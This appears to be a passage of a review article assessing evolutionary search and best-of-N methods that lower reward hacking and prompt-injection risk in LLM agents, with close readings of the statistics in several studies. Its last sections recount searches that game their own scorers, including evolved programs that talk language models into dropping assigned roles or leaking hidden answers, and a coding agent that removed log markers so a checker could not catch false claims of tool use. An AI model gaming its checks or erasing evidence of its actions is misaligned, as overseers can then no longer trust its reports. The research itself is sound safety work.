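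The abstract gives the GPT-4 results as reductions of 39% and 15.23%, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, LCO roughly halved the share of runs with rising toxicity and cut the share of unsafe runs by more than two-thirds. The drop in unsafe runs is too large to attribute to chance. The percentages fit about 144 runs per method, which would mean 32 unsafe runs for the ordinary GPT-4 agent and 10 for LCO.

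The tweet results vary more. Toxicity clearly rose in the ordinary GPT-4 agent's runs but tended to fall slightly with LCO. GPT-3.5's 54.54% was already close to the 50% expected by chance, so there was little reward hacking to prevent.

Wan and colleagues write that LCO beat all the baselines on both safety measures with every model, but their table contains two exceptions. With Qwen, toxicity rose in fewer runs under the safety-priority prompt than under LCO. That gap may be only about two runs, because Qwen's percentages are consistent with as few as 20 usable runs per method. With GPT-4, self-checking and LCO had the same share of unsafe runs, but self-checking greatly reduced helpfulness, which LCO mostly avoided.

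The safety-priority prompt also got a higher helpfulness score than LCO on all three models in the table. LCO's clearest advantage over this prompt is its rate of unsafe agent behavior, which was less than half the prompt's rate on each model. A general instruction to behave well often has a limited effect. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.21 points on average.

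The helpfulness scores don't show whether LCO preserved task performance, because they also depend on safety. Qwen's rise from 6.69 to 7.06 with LCO could mean that it finished more tasks or just that it broke fewer rules.

### Constraints without evolution

Wan and colleagues also tested the two parts of LCO separately. Combining their ablation with the main results gives this table:

| Version | Rising toxicity, GPT-3.5 | Rising toxicity, GPT-4 | Unsafe runs, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe runs, GPT-4 |
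|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 54.54% | 76.00% | 31.69% | 22.22% |
| Constraints only | 47.36% | 41.66% | 7.09% | 2.08% |
| Evolution only | 55.69% | 60.52% | 6.25% | 2.78% |
| Full LCO, as given in the ablation | 46.15% | 36.73% | 2.08% | 0.69% |
| Full LCO, as given in the main results | 46.15% | 36.73% | 6.99% | 6.99% |

For tweets, the constraints accounted for most of the improvement. On GPT-4, they alone lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity by 34 points, compared with 39 for the full method. Evolution alone lowered it by 15 points on GPT-4 and not at all on GPT-3.5, which is a weak result for a search whose fitness score was toxicity itself. Evolution may have made the tweets less toxic overall without affecting the trend, but the growth rate doesn't measure overall toxicity.

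A further test also suggests that the constraints matter. The researchers kept GPT-3.5 as the agent and had different models write its constraints. Toxicity rose in 52.38% of runs with Qwen's constraints, 46.15% with GPT-3.5's own and 36.36% with Llama's. Wan and colleagues conclude that LCO isn't very sensitive to which model writes the constraints, since every version did better than no constraints. But the best and worst versions differ by 16 percentage points, more than the gain from using GPT-3.5's own constraints, so better instructions seem to help more than the search does.

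The constraints also worked far better than the general safety-priority prompt. With the general prompt on GPT-4, toxicity rose in 70.00% of runs and 16.23% of agent runs were unsafe, compared with 41.66% and 2.08% with the constraints alone. Both methods only add text to the prompt. The constraints require one extra model call per task, and they describe what could go wrong in that particular task. But they may become less effective in long tasks, because the model writes them only once, at the start. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) predicts that prompts against reward hacking will become less effective as an agent's history gets longer, but doesn't test this.

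Evolution looks much better in the agent tasks. Without any written constraints, it lowered the share of unsafe runs to 6.25% on GPT-3.5 and 2.78% on GPT-4, and GPT-4's helpfulness stayed at 7.57. Its unsafe rate was about the same as the rate for constraints alone, although Wan and colleagues describe evolution's rate as high for a safety method. If each version had about 144 runs, the two methods differed by one unsafe run on each model.

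However, the evolution-only version also has five samples to choose from, and GPT-4o rates the actions and makes the final choice, with instructions to pick a safe one. When GPT-3.5 is the agent, a stronger model therefore reviews every action. It is unclear how much, if anything, crossover and mutation contributed to the result.

Whether combining the two parts helps depends on which results for full LCO are correct. The ablation gives unsafe rates of 2.08% and 0.69%, lower than either part achieved alone. The main results give 6.99% for both models, which is about the same as either part alone on GPT-3.5 and worse than both on GPT-4. The helpfulness and pairwise safety scores for GPT-4 are identical in the two tables, which suggests that they describe the same runs. Both 6.99% (10 of 143 runs) and 0.69% (1 of 144) correspond to whole numbers of runs, so a misplaced digit seems less likely.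 The researchers may have had GPT-4 assess the runs twice.

In pairwise comparisons judged by GPT-4, the full method, which combines evolution and constraints, scored 0.70 against the ordinary agent, compared with 0.57 for evolution alone and 0.44 for constraints alone. On GPT-3.5, the scores were 0.72, 0.60 and 0.67.

In Wan and colleagues' explanation, the constraints make the agent aware of what it shouldn't do, and the search finds outputs that respect those limits and still serve the goal. They support this with graphs of engagement, which GPT-3.5 rated by comparing tweets. With GPT-3.5 as the agent, engagement rose steadily under full LCO and under evolution alone, but not under constraints alone. This is the best evidence that the search improved the tweets. The cause is unclear, because neither the fitness score nor the final selection rewards engagement. Having several fresh samples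 at each turn might have been enough to raise it.

### Larger populations and more rounds

If evolution matters, a larger population should make a difference, since it offers more parents and more variety. The researchers tested this on agent tasks:

| Initial population | Unsafe runs | Helpfulness | Tokens per task | Model calls per task | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 18.84% | 6.71 | 1,030 | 4.6 | 2.56 s |
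| 1 | 8.57% | 6.36 | 2,010 | 8.2 | 4.50 s |
| 3 | 4.35% | 6.52 | 4,890 | 24.4 | 9.30 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 6.73 | 6,830 | 34.5 | 12.50 s |

A single initial candidate achieved about 70% of the total reduction. Crossover needs two candidates, so this part of the reduction probably comes from the constraints and from checking the action before the agent carries it out. Mutation may have helped too.

The rest of the gain is small in absolute terms. Each setting had about 70 runs, of which 13 were unsafe for the ordinary agent, 6 for a population of one, and 3 each for populations of three and five. The difference of three runs between a population of one and the larger populations could easily be due to chance. The drop from 4.35% to 4.29% between populations of three and five only reflects one extra run in the total, although Wan and colleagues write that a larger population consistently lowers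 the unsafe rate. They recommend a population of three as the best balance. A population of five takes about 7.5 times as many model calls as the ordinary agent and nearly five times as long.

More generations didn't help either. As the number of rounds increased, the share of unsafe runs went from 6% to 4% to 8% on GPT-3.5, and from 6% to 0% to 4% on GPT-4. Each setting had about 50 runs, so the counts ranged from two to four unsafe runs on GPT-3.5 and from zero to three on GPT-4. The researchers suggest that an agent choosing one action at a time has too few options for further rounds to find anything new. That seems plausible for a to-do list, where the agent can delete an item, edit it, skip it or stop. With so few options, the experiment can't show much about repeated evolution, which might be more useful for whole plans.

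### Errors and competing agents

Two further tests put the agents under more pressure. In the first, the researchers raised the maximum number of simulated errors per run from zero to three. The ordinary GPT-3.5 agent was unsafe in 10% of runs with no errors, 14% with at most one, 32% with at most two and 8% with at most three. The researchers suspect that the agent gave up early when errors were very frequent, so it had less time to do anything unsafe. LCO's corresponding rates on GPT-3.5 were 6%, 2%, 2% and 0%.

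GPT-4 had less room for improvement in this test. Its ordinary agent's rate fell from 10% with no errors to about 4% with at most two errors, where LCO's rate was the same. At the other settings, the differences were two to four runs out of about 50.

In the second test, four copies of an agent competed for attention. After each round, GPT-3.5 chose the most engaging of their tweets, and all four agents used it as the starting point for the next one. Toxicity rose in 68.88% of runs with ordinary GPT-4 agents, compared with 26.08% with LCO. With GPT-3.5 agents, the figures were 50.00% and 47.05%. This test partly answers the objection that LCO selects tweets only for safety, because the most engaging tweet won each round. But in the LCO runs, it competed only against tweets that LCO had also filtered. In a real contest, unfiltered agents might attract more attention and push the filtered ones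 out.

### The missing controls

The most relevant comparison for evolutionary search would be best-of-N with the same constraints, GPT-4o selector and option to halt. For tweets, the program could draw nine samples instead of five plus four children, which takes the same number of calls. For agents, the budget for a population of five would cover about six or seven samples per action, plus the selection. If these versions matched LCO, the children would have added nothing. Wan and colleagues don't report such a test, so their results support the combination of constraints, extra samples and filtering, but don't show whether the evolutionary step helped. A study in the next section includes a best-of-7 control.

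The tweet experiment also needs a second measure of toxicity, because Perspective scores both guide the search and serve as the reported results. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds overoptimisation in best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, so it is a risk here even without evolution. An independent check would have been easy to add, such as Detoxify, the open-source classifier that *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses to measure the toxicity of agents' messages.

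The final selection makes the tweet results harder to interpret. Picking the safest of nine tweets at every turn, regardless of how engaging it is, should limit toxicity with or without crossover. The goal also differs somewhat from that of the ordinary agent, which only tries to attract attention. A fairer test would select the most engaging tweet below a fixed toxicity limit, or apply the same safety filter to the baselines.

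In the agent tasks, the selector GPT-4o and the assessor GPT-4 are both OpenAI models and may share blind spots. In a validation test with a mix of risky actions, overly cautious ones, and safe and effective ones, GPT-4o picked the correct action 92.5% of the time, Llama 3.1 92.31%, and Qwen2.5 87.18%. These percentages fit a test of only about 40 cases, in which 37 correct choices would be consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to 97%. The test also doesn't measure how accurately GPT-4 identifies unsafe runs, which the headline figure depends on, because it covers only the choice between actions.

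### Stated limits and the published version

Wan and colleagues list the extra computation as the method's first limitation, though they consider it acceptable because LCO needs no training and works with any existing model. They tested only tweets and simulated tool use, and other tasks may lead to other kinds of reward hacking. They also note that LCO depends on the reasoning and safety training of the model it runs on. A model can't write a constraint against a danger it doesn't recognise. All four models tested are now old, and newer ones may write better constraints or find less obvious hacks.

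The paper appeared in May 2026, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published a version in its *Findings* in July. Its abstract gives the same main figures but calls the second part "guided evolutionary exploration". It also links to the code, which other researchers could use to run the missing best-of-N comparison. No independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

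## Experiments that score safety and task success together

The tests of LLM-based Constraint Optimization didn't show whether plain sampling with the same safety filter would have worked as well. In September 2026, Jiang and colleagues presented Multi-Objective Agent Evolution (MOAE) and compared it with best-of-7 sampling, using the same agent, scorers, selection rule and number of runs for both. MOAE had higher task scores on all three models tested, but it was safer on only two, and its safety lead was small on a larger set of new requests.

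### How Multi-Objective Agent Evolution works

Each candidate in MOAE consists of a short execution policy and the agent's complete run under that policy. The policy is a set of rules about planning, using tools, checking results and stopping. MOAE scores the run for task success, quality of procedure and safety risk. The risk score goes from 0 to 1 and measures only how far untrusted text influenced the agent. For example, a search result might contain a planted instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. An agent that acts on the instruction gets a higher risk score than one that only copies it into its planning notes.

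The search starts with one run under a default policy. In each of two generations, it adds one child for each of the three objectives, for a total of seven runs. The parents come from a Pareto archive of the non-dominated runs. For the safety child, the program picks the archived run with the lowest risk among those whose task score is within 0.02 of the best. This excludes runs that were safe only because the agent did almost nothing. A language model then reads the parent's policy, a summary of its run, its scores and the scorer's comments, and rewrites the policy to lower the risk. The agent carries out the new policy from scratch, without seeing the parent's run.

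At the end, the program chooses a run with the rule described earlier, which puts procedure first among the runs that match or beat the initial one on task success and safety. The next request starts from the default policy again. MOAE therefore searches for one good output, although it mutates an instruction. Every child has a single parent, so without crossover the results can't show whether combining two good runs helps.

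### Results on TravelPlanner

Jiang and colleagues ran all 180 TravelPlanner validation requests with three models. The last row for each model shows what happens if the program picks the run with the lowest risk and ignores everything else:

| Model | Method | Task score | Safety risk | Tokens per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Single run | 0.493 | 0.533 | 59,000 |
| | Best-of-7 | 0.557 | 0.369 | 477,000 |
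| | MOAE | 0.585 | 0.400 | 451,000 |
| | MOAE, lowest risk | 0.497 | 0.129 | 451,000 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Single run | 0.748 | 0.304 | 57,000 |
| | Best-of-7 | 0.816 | 0.280 | 392,000 |
| | MOAE | 0.844 | 0.208 | 397,000 |
| | MOAE, lowest risk | 0.650 | 0.063 | 397,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Single run | 0.631 | 0.275 | 60,000 |
| | Best-of-7 | 0.705 | 0.244 | 438,000 |
| | MOAE | 0.726 | 0.179 | 396,000 |
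| | MOAE, lowest risk | 0.538 | 0.022 | 396,000 |

The selection rule practically guarantees that MOAE does better than a single run, so the comparison with best-of-7 is more informative. MOAE and best-of-7 both make seven runs, and their token counts differ by at most 10%. The six calls that rewrite policies use only about 12,000 tokens in total on the two local models.

Best-of-7 achieved 70% to 78% of MOAE's gain in task score on each model. Its share of MOAE's risk reduction varied far more, from a quarter on Gemma and a third on DeepSeek to over 100% on Qwen3.

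The other evolutionary methods' results also depended on the model. The researchers tested a weighted-sum search and adapted versions of three existing systems, GEPA, MOCHA and EvoAgent, again with seven runs each. Counting MOAE, the five searches ended with lower risk than plain best-of-7 sampling in just eight of 15 comparisons. All five did so on Gemma, two on DeepSeek, and only MOCHA on Qwen3. GEPA searches only for task success, so it was less likely to reduce risk.

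### The price of choosing the safest run

Choosing the lowest-risk run cut Qwen3's risk from 0.400 to 0.129, but its task score fell from 0.585 to 0.497, almost exactly the score of a single run. On Gemma and DeepSeek, the lowest-risk runs scored about 0.1 below a single run on the task. With Gemma, the user would get a risk of 0.063 instead of 0.208, but a task score of 0.650 instead of 0.844.

These alternatives come from the same seven runs, so a user can change the preference without repeating the search. In the earlier example of a three-day trip on $1,200, the initial run left out the return journey and followed an instruction planted in a tool's output, which gave it a task score of 0.650 and a risk of 0.900. All three children in the first generation scored 0.975 on the task, with risks of 0.230 to 0.300. In the second generation, one child met every constraint at a risk of 0.230,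 and another reached a risk of 0.200 but broke a constraint. The normal rule returned the first, while a rule that put safety first would have returned the second.

In this example, the first generation's safest child came from the mutation meant to improve the task score, while the safety mutation's child had a risk of 0.300. Across all requests, 25% of safety mutations lowered the parent's risk, 21% of task mutations raised its task score, and 13% of procedure mutations improved its procedure. Some parents already had perfect scores, but even so, most rewrites didn't achieve their purpose, and the search relied on scoring to find the ones that did. MOAE returned a child instead of the initial run for 101 requests, and 27 of those children came from safety mutations.

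Jiang and colleagues report lowest-risk choices only for MOAE. Best-of-7 also has seven runs to choose from, and its safest run may often have been passed over for one with a slightly better procedure. Without the lowest-risk results for best-of-7, we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.400 to 0.129 required evolution.

### How best-of-7 got different samples

Best-of-7 is only useful if its seven runs differ, and the paper's appendix is inconsistent about what made them differ. According to one passage, Gemma and Qwen3 used deterministic decoding, which should make seven runs of the same prompt nearly identical. Elsewhere, the appendix describes best-of-7's runs as stochastic, and its list of settings gives a temperature of 0.6 with a note that best-of-7 is "variant". Best-of-7 probably used several temperatures, but the appendix doesn't list them.

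The samples did vary on Gemma. About 28% of best-of-7's later runs produced a new trade-off that no earlier run dominated, compared with 36% of MOAE's children. But temperatures that were too low or too high could have weakened best-of-7, and better tuning might have narrowed the gap on Gemma. DeepSeek ran through its developer's own service, so the statement about deterministic decoding doesn't apply to it.

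### Which parts of the search mattered

The researchers removed one part of MOAE at a time on Gemma. Adding best-of-7 to their ablation gives this table, in which every figure is a change from a single run:

| Version | Task score | Safety risk | Extra requests with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MOAE | +0.096 | −0.096 | 13 |
| Without the archive | +0.087 | −0.079 | 10 |
| Without the scorer's comments | +0.047 | −0.079 | 6 |
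| Without directed mutation | +0.044 | −0.055 | 5 |
| Best-of-7 | +0.068 | −0.024 | – |

Without the comments or directed mutation, the search improved the task score less than best-of-7 did. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' stripped-down search performed worse than plain sampling.

For safety, by contrast, every version of the search lowered Gemma's risk more than best-of-7 did. This may be because the rewriting model was asked to improve safety and could add suitable rules even without comments. The agent's standing prompt already included a rule to ignore instructions in tool outputs. If best-of-7 used the same prompt, as the description of the setup implies, the gap can't be due to a missing general warning, but it could be due to rules written for the particular request.

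The archive seems to matter less. Removing it raised risk by 0.017. On Gemma, the weighted-sum search had almost the same risk as MOAE (0.207 against 0.208) but a lower task score (0.792 against 0.844).

Jiang and colleagues also measured how often a search found at least one run that beat the initial one on all three objectives. MOAE did so for 25 of the 180 requests, compared with 17 each for best-of-7 and the weighted sum, and 16 for MOAE without its archive. Several of the confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers claim only a "potential search advantage".

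### New requests and repeated runs

The gap between MOAE and best-of-7 shrank on 200 requests from TravelPlanner's test set. The researchers fixed all prompts and rules before this test, which apparently used Gemma:

| Method | Task score | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|
| Single run | 0.781 | 0.281 |
| Weighted-sum search | 0.840 | 0.216 |
| Best-of-7 | 0.852 | 0.194 |
| MOAE | 0.861 | 0.181 |

On the test requests, best-of-7 achieved 89% of MOAE's gain in task score and 87% of its reduction in risk, leaving MOAE ahead by 0.009 on the task and 0.013 on risk. On the validation requests, best-of-7 had achieved only 25% of MOAE's risk reduction with Gemma. The test requests are the fairer comparison because the researchers had used some of the validation requests to set the scorer's weights and thresholds.

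A smaller test compared three methods, each run with three random seeds on the same fixed set of requests. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 40. Average risk was 0.174 for MOAE (standard deviation between seeds 0.011), 0.184 for best-of-7 (0.005) and 0.168 for MOCHA (0.023). With this much variation, three seeds are too few to rank the methods reliably on safety.

In the repeated runs, MOAE's task score was 0.879 and best-of-7's was 0.778. This gap of 0.101 is hard to reconcile with the gap of 0.009 on the 200 requests. A harder set of requests doesn't explain the discrepancy, because MOAE scored higher on the smaller set while best-of-7 scored lower. The paper also reports that MOAE beat MOCHA on procedure by 0.034, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.066, but the averages in its table differ by only 0.003.

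### Resisting attacks in AgentDojo

TravelPlanner's risk score is the researchers' own measure, and the search uses it to choose parents. AgentDojo provides a separate test of whether an attack succeeded. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes the benchmark's original release, which has 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases for agents that use tools. The tasks cover banking, Slack messages, travel and office work (*The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, 2026). Each security test pairs a legitimate request with an attacker's goal, and the attacker's instruction reaches the agent through the data it reads. A program checks the tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment to determine whether the attack worked, for instance whether the agent sent money to the attacker.

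Jiang and colleagues used 64 attacked cases in each of three settings, about a tenth of the number in the original release. They report percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Setting | Method | User's task completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, official attacks | Single run | 29 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| | Best-of-7 | 33 of 64 | 5 of 64 |
| | MOAE | 37 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| Gemma, direct injection | Single run | 24 of 62 | 3 of 62 |
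| | Best-of-7 | 25 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| | MOAE | 26 of 62 | 0 of 62 |
| Gemma, Tool Knowledge attack | Single run | 21 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| | Best-of-7 | 21 of 64 | 0 of 64 |
| | MOAE | 26 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

In the direct-injection setting, the percentages for a single run and for MOAE are consistent with a total of 62 cases, but the appendix gives 64. With so few cases, the two missing ones could affect the results.

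The Qwen3 result is the best evidence here that the evolutionary search made an agent safer than plain sampling could. Best-of-7 prevented only one of the six successful attacks, while MOAE prevented all six and completed more of the users' tasks, so refusing to act can't fully explain the improvement in safety. The benchmark's own program, rather than the search's risk score, determined which attacks had succeeded.

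The comparison still depends on five cases. If both methods were equally vulnerable and exactly five cases separated them, all five would favor the same method about 6% of the time. Counting Gemma's one success under best-of-7 as a sixth case lowers the figure to about 3%. Attacks could also still succeed against MOAE, since a true success rate of 4.6% would produce no successes in 64 cases 5% of the time. The attacks may also be easier to resist than those of a determined opponent, since *AgentDojo* calls the ones in its first release "relatively simple".

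The selection rule may have disadvantaged best-of-7 again. Among the runs that passed the filter, it ranked procedure ahead of safety, so best-of-7 could have returned a run where the attack worked even if another of its seven runs had resisted. Ranking safety first would show how many of the five attacks plain sampling could have avoided.

A search over complete runs also needs a harmless environment to run them in. In AgentDojo, the program can discard a run in which the agent paid the attacker. With a real bank account, the money would be gone before the search had scored the run. LLM-based Constraint Optimization avoids this by filtering each action before the agent carries it out. MOAE would have to search in a simulator and then run the winning policy in the real environment, where the outcome might differ.

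### Programs that control agents

Searches for reusable programs and prompts have also scored safety and task success together. In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) evolved Python programs that control how several copies of a model work on a question. They started from seven hand-designed programs and added ten new ones in each of 20 generations. A language model made each child by mutating one program or crossing two. *AgentBreeder* grouped similar programs and chose parents from the Pareto-optimal ones in each group.

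They ran three separate searches. Each combined safety with one capability test: DROP (reading comprehension), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) or GPQA (science questions). The safety test used prompts designed to get harmful answers, and a judge checked the replies against a list of principles. A separate test of truthful answers measured helpfulness. The safest starting program scored 40.8% for safety and 85.2% for helpfulness. The table compares it with the program that Rosser and Foerster chose from each search as the best overall:

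| Search | Capability of safest starting program | Capability of chosen program | Safety of chosen program | Helpfulness of chosen program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 71.4 | 62.0 | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| MMLU | 79.2 | 84.0 | 84.4% | 76.0% |
| GPQA | 30.8 | 36.8 | 49.2% | 86.8% |

The abstract reports an average safety gain of 79.4% "while maintaining or improving capability scores". The gain is relative to the safest starting program, and it averages two gains of more than 100% with one of about 21%. But capability fell on DROP, where the chosen program scored 9.4 points below the safest starting program and 16 below the most capable one. On MMLU, capability rose but helpfulness fell by about nine points. The GPQA program improved on all three measures, but its safety gain of 8.4 points is less than two standard errors on 250 test prompts. Another program from that search scored even higher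 on safety, but largely by refusing questions, so the researchers excluded it.

A search for capability alone, with the same number of generations and children, improved safety only modestly, so generating about 200 programs isn't enough to make them safe. But only the combined search received mutation instructions about safety, and no control sampled programs independently, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting for safety from the effect of asking for it.

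### Prompts with safety rules

In *Survival of the Safest*, published in October 2024, Sinha, Cui and colleagues evolved prompts for six simple tasks, mostly with GPT-3.5. The search improved the prompts for one objective until progress stopped, did the same for the other, and then combined the surviving prompts. It used about 12,000 model calls. A trained safety model measured how often the evolved prompt led the model to help with a malicious request.

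The clearest trade-off appeared in a task about spelling patterns. When the final ranking counted only task success, the best prompt scored 0.710 on the task and 0.440 on security. When the ranking weighted task success and security equally, the best prompt scored 0.610 and 0.933. Other prompts in the same pool fell in between, such as one that scored 0.680 and 0.827. On sentiment analysis, however, PromptBreeder, which optimises only the task, matched the combined search on both measures, with 0.930 and 1.000.

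One of the evolved sentiment prompts tells the model not to support illegal, harmful or unethical activities, and to return only the sentiment of the text. The instructions for the security mutation had suggested adding rules about respectful answers and about the format of inputs and outputs. A person could have written such a prompt in a few minutes. Sinha and colleagues didn't test a hand-written version, so the experiment doesn't show that 12,000 calls were worth making. The task also makes safety unusually easy to achieve, since refusing to help with a crime doesn't make a model worse at classifying sentiment.

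### Safety gains on unfamiliar tasks

Reusable programs also have to work on tasks that the search never saw. Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, tested this with coding agents. They evolved the whole harness around a model, including its prompts, tools and checks, and ran the finished code to see whether it worked and whether a known exploit could break it. Their method runs several searches side by side with different weights. Each one favors improvement on whichever objective is furthest, after weighting, from the best result so far. The table gives results on the 30 tasks used for the search:

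| Search | Working code | Secure code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evolution | 20 | 17 | 14 |
| Functionality only | 22 | 18 | 17 |
| Security only | 21 | 20 | 14 |
| Weighted sum | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Fixed security floor | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Harmony Harness | 23 | 28 | 23 |

Searching for security alone increased the number of secure programs by three but did not increase the number that were both secure and working. The fixed floor also did little for security, probably because the search did not reward a harness for improving further once it had passed. The paper describes these figures as averages of three runs, yet they all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which would be surprising for averages.

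On 30 tasks with unfamiliar kinds of vulnerability, Harmony Harness's security gain fell from 11 tasks to six. The gain from a competing search that combined the objectives into one score fell from six tasks to none. On 357 tasks from another benchmark, the evolved harness gained 15.5 percentage points in security and lost 2.0 in functionality. Yu and colleagues found that better harnesses often improved both objectives together, so improving safety doesn't always reduce task success much.

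These studies support the conclusion that a search is much more likely to find safe candidates if safety is part of the score, and this probably applies to single outputs too. Their figures for transfer apply less directly, because MOAE returns the run it scored, which doesn't have to generalise to other requests. But MOAE's scorer can still miss an unfamiliar attack, much as an evolved harness can fail to stop one.

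### What best-of-7 can and cannot rule out

In MOAE's experiments, best-of-7 controls for extra runs, extra tokens and the chance to pick the best result. These three factors are enough to explain the whole reduction in risk on Qwen3's TravelPlanner requests and most of it on the 200 new requests. They explain little of it on Qwen3's AgentDojo cases, unless a different selection rule would have found safe runs among best-of-7's samples.

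The control does not receive rules written in response to a failed run, but a further baseline could. The program would make one run, have the model write an improved policy from the scorer's comments, then carry out that policy six times. This would also take seven runs, but without repeated mutation or an archive. If it did as well as MOAE, the safety gain would come from a better instruction and more samples, and the second generation would be unnecessary. None of these studies includes this test.

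Settling the question would take more cases than Jiang and colleagues used. On Qwen3, attacks succeeded in 7.8% of cases with best-of-7. If the rate with the evolutionary search were 2%, an experiment would need about 210 cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AgentDojo's original 629 cases would be more than enough.

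## Cases in which the search exploited its own score

Because AgentDojo had a separate check, the search couldn't succeed by exploiting flaws in its own risk score. Most evolutionary searches have no such check, and researchers have found some of them exploiting flaws in their scores in translation, mathematics and the design of coding agents.

### Translations bred for a metric

*Breeding Machine Translations* (Jon and Bojar, 2023) contains some of the earliest and most detailed measurements of a search exploiting its own score. The study evolved English translations of 150 Czech sentences. A translation model supplied 40 versions of each sentence, and the program copied each version 50 times to fill a population of 2,000, then ran 300 generations. As in a classical genetic algorithm, crossover swapped the ends of two translations, and mutation replaced, added or deleted single tokens. No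 language model rewrote the new translations, so only selection by the fitness score could keep them grammatical.

The fitness scores were standard measures of translation quality. ChrF and BLEU count the characters or words that a translation shares with a reference translation. QE and CMT20 are neural metrics from the COMET family, trained on human ratings. CMT20 also uses a reference, while QE uses only the original sentence. Because a real user has no reference, the program usually compared candidates with the 40 initial versions instead. Jon and Bojar then measured the results with UniTE, the metric they trusted most, which the search never used.

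The model's most probable translations averaged 0.300 on UniTE. The table compares picking the best of the 40 versions with evolving new ones for the same score:

| Fitness score | Best of 40: fitness | Best of 40: UniTE | Evolved: fitness | Evolved: UniTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE | 0.384 | 0.327 | 0.555 | 0.032 |
| CMT20 | 0.585 | 0.341 | 0.619 | 0.336 |
| ChrF | 56.9 | 0.306 | 57.9 | 0.044 |
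| ChrF, with a human reference | 65.4 | 0.382 | 87.1 | −0.078 |
| QE, CMT20 and BLEU added together | – | 0.369 | – | 0.395 |

QE was good enough to choose among 40 ordinary translations, but evolving translations to raise their QE scores ruined them, a danger that theory predicts. Evolution had a much larger budget, up to 600,000 scored candidates per sentence, but more samples from the translation model would rarely have included the kind of text that evolution produced. QE gave higher scores to text with extra adjectives, names and rare words. In one case, evolution changed the model's correct translation, "Model was killed by chef.", to "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier".

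Even with a human translation as the reference, the search still exploited ChrF, raising it to 87.1 while UniTE fell below zero. CMT20 was much more reliable. Evolving for it with a human reference raised UniTE to 0.588, compared with 0.477 for the best of 40.

Jon and Bojar also searched for flaws in the metrics by letting mutation insert any word from an English word list. Evolution raised the QE score of 148 of the 150 sentences, and the UniTE score fell for 142 of those. With CMT20, the score rose for 128 sentences, and the UniTE score fell for 57 of them. Nobody rated the translations by hand, so the evidence that they got worse depends on UniTE being right. The metrics also have similar designs and training data, so UniTE may fail to detect some of the same damage as QE.

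### Loopholes in mathematical checkers

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and reported a "cheating phenomenon", in which its programs sometimes found loopholes in the checker instead of solutions. Many results were still genuine. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of the problems and matched it on 36.

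Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. Researchers used AlphaEvolve to search for a counterexample. As Tao (2025) explains in the blog post *math discovery at scale*, their first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many of the vertices in almost the same spot, which made the distances indistinguishable. The final scoring rule divided the error by the square of the polygon's shortest side, so crowding the vertices together no longer improved the score. Under that rule, the search found polygons in which every vertex had three others at equal distance, which mathematicians already knew to be possible, but none with four.

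In another problem, the goal is to find the largest flat shape, or "sofa", that can get around a right-angled corner in a corridor. If the sofa's position is checked only at certain moments, it can pass through a wall between checks. Georgiev and colleagues therefore counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. The search still came within 0.02% of the known optimum. In a three-dimensional version, it found a sofa with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the best earlier candidate. The researchers estimate the new sofa's true volume at 1.84, so the cautious rule lowered its score by less than 2%.

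An exact checker can also test too few cases. In a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues scored programs only on grids whose side length was a perfect square. The search found the optimal tiling for all these grids, but a winning program was unreliable on other sizes.

### Language models inside the score

In two informal experiments in the same study, the score depended on a language model. In the first, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program could pay to question a cheap language model that knew the function but had been told not to reveal it. After a while, the programs phrased their questions so that the model sometimes revealed the function, and the best programs simply got it to do so as quickly as possible. The researchers then limited the model to answering "yes" or "no", which stopped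 these leaks, but its answers to difficult questions were often wrong.

The second experiment used a logic puzzle in which three guards stood in front of doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third answered truthfully only about a particular door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

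The search found a logically perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood its convoluted questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. Later programs told the guards to drop their assigned roles and tell the truth, and one program earned the full $110 with this trick. Georgiev and colleagues could follow the change because the questions were readable and the model's notes included a proposal to attack the simulation itself.

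A judge that reads a candidate can be influenced in the same way, because the candidate's text becomes part of the judge's prompt. These experiments don't show how often this would happen with a strong judge. The researchers chose very cheap models because scoring one program took dozens or hundreds of calls.

### A coding agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents by having them modify their own code. One experiment, which bears more directly on safety, was meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The checker relied on special markers in the agent's log to identify real tool use.

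One line of descendants improved the logging and made some real progress. Another agent scored highly after removing the markers that the checker needed to detect false claims, despite instructions not to change them. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, which they found made this kind of hacking less common, but the agent could still disable the check by changing the log.

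### A simulation of selection on alignment tests

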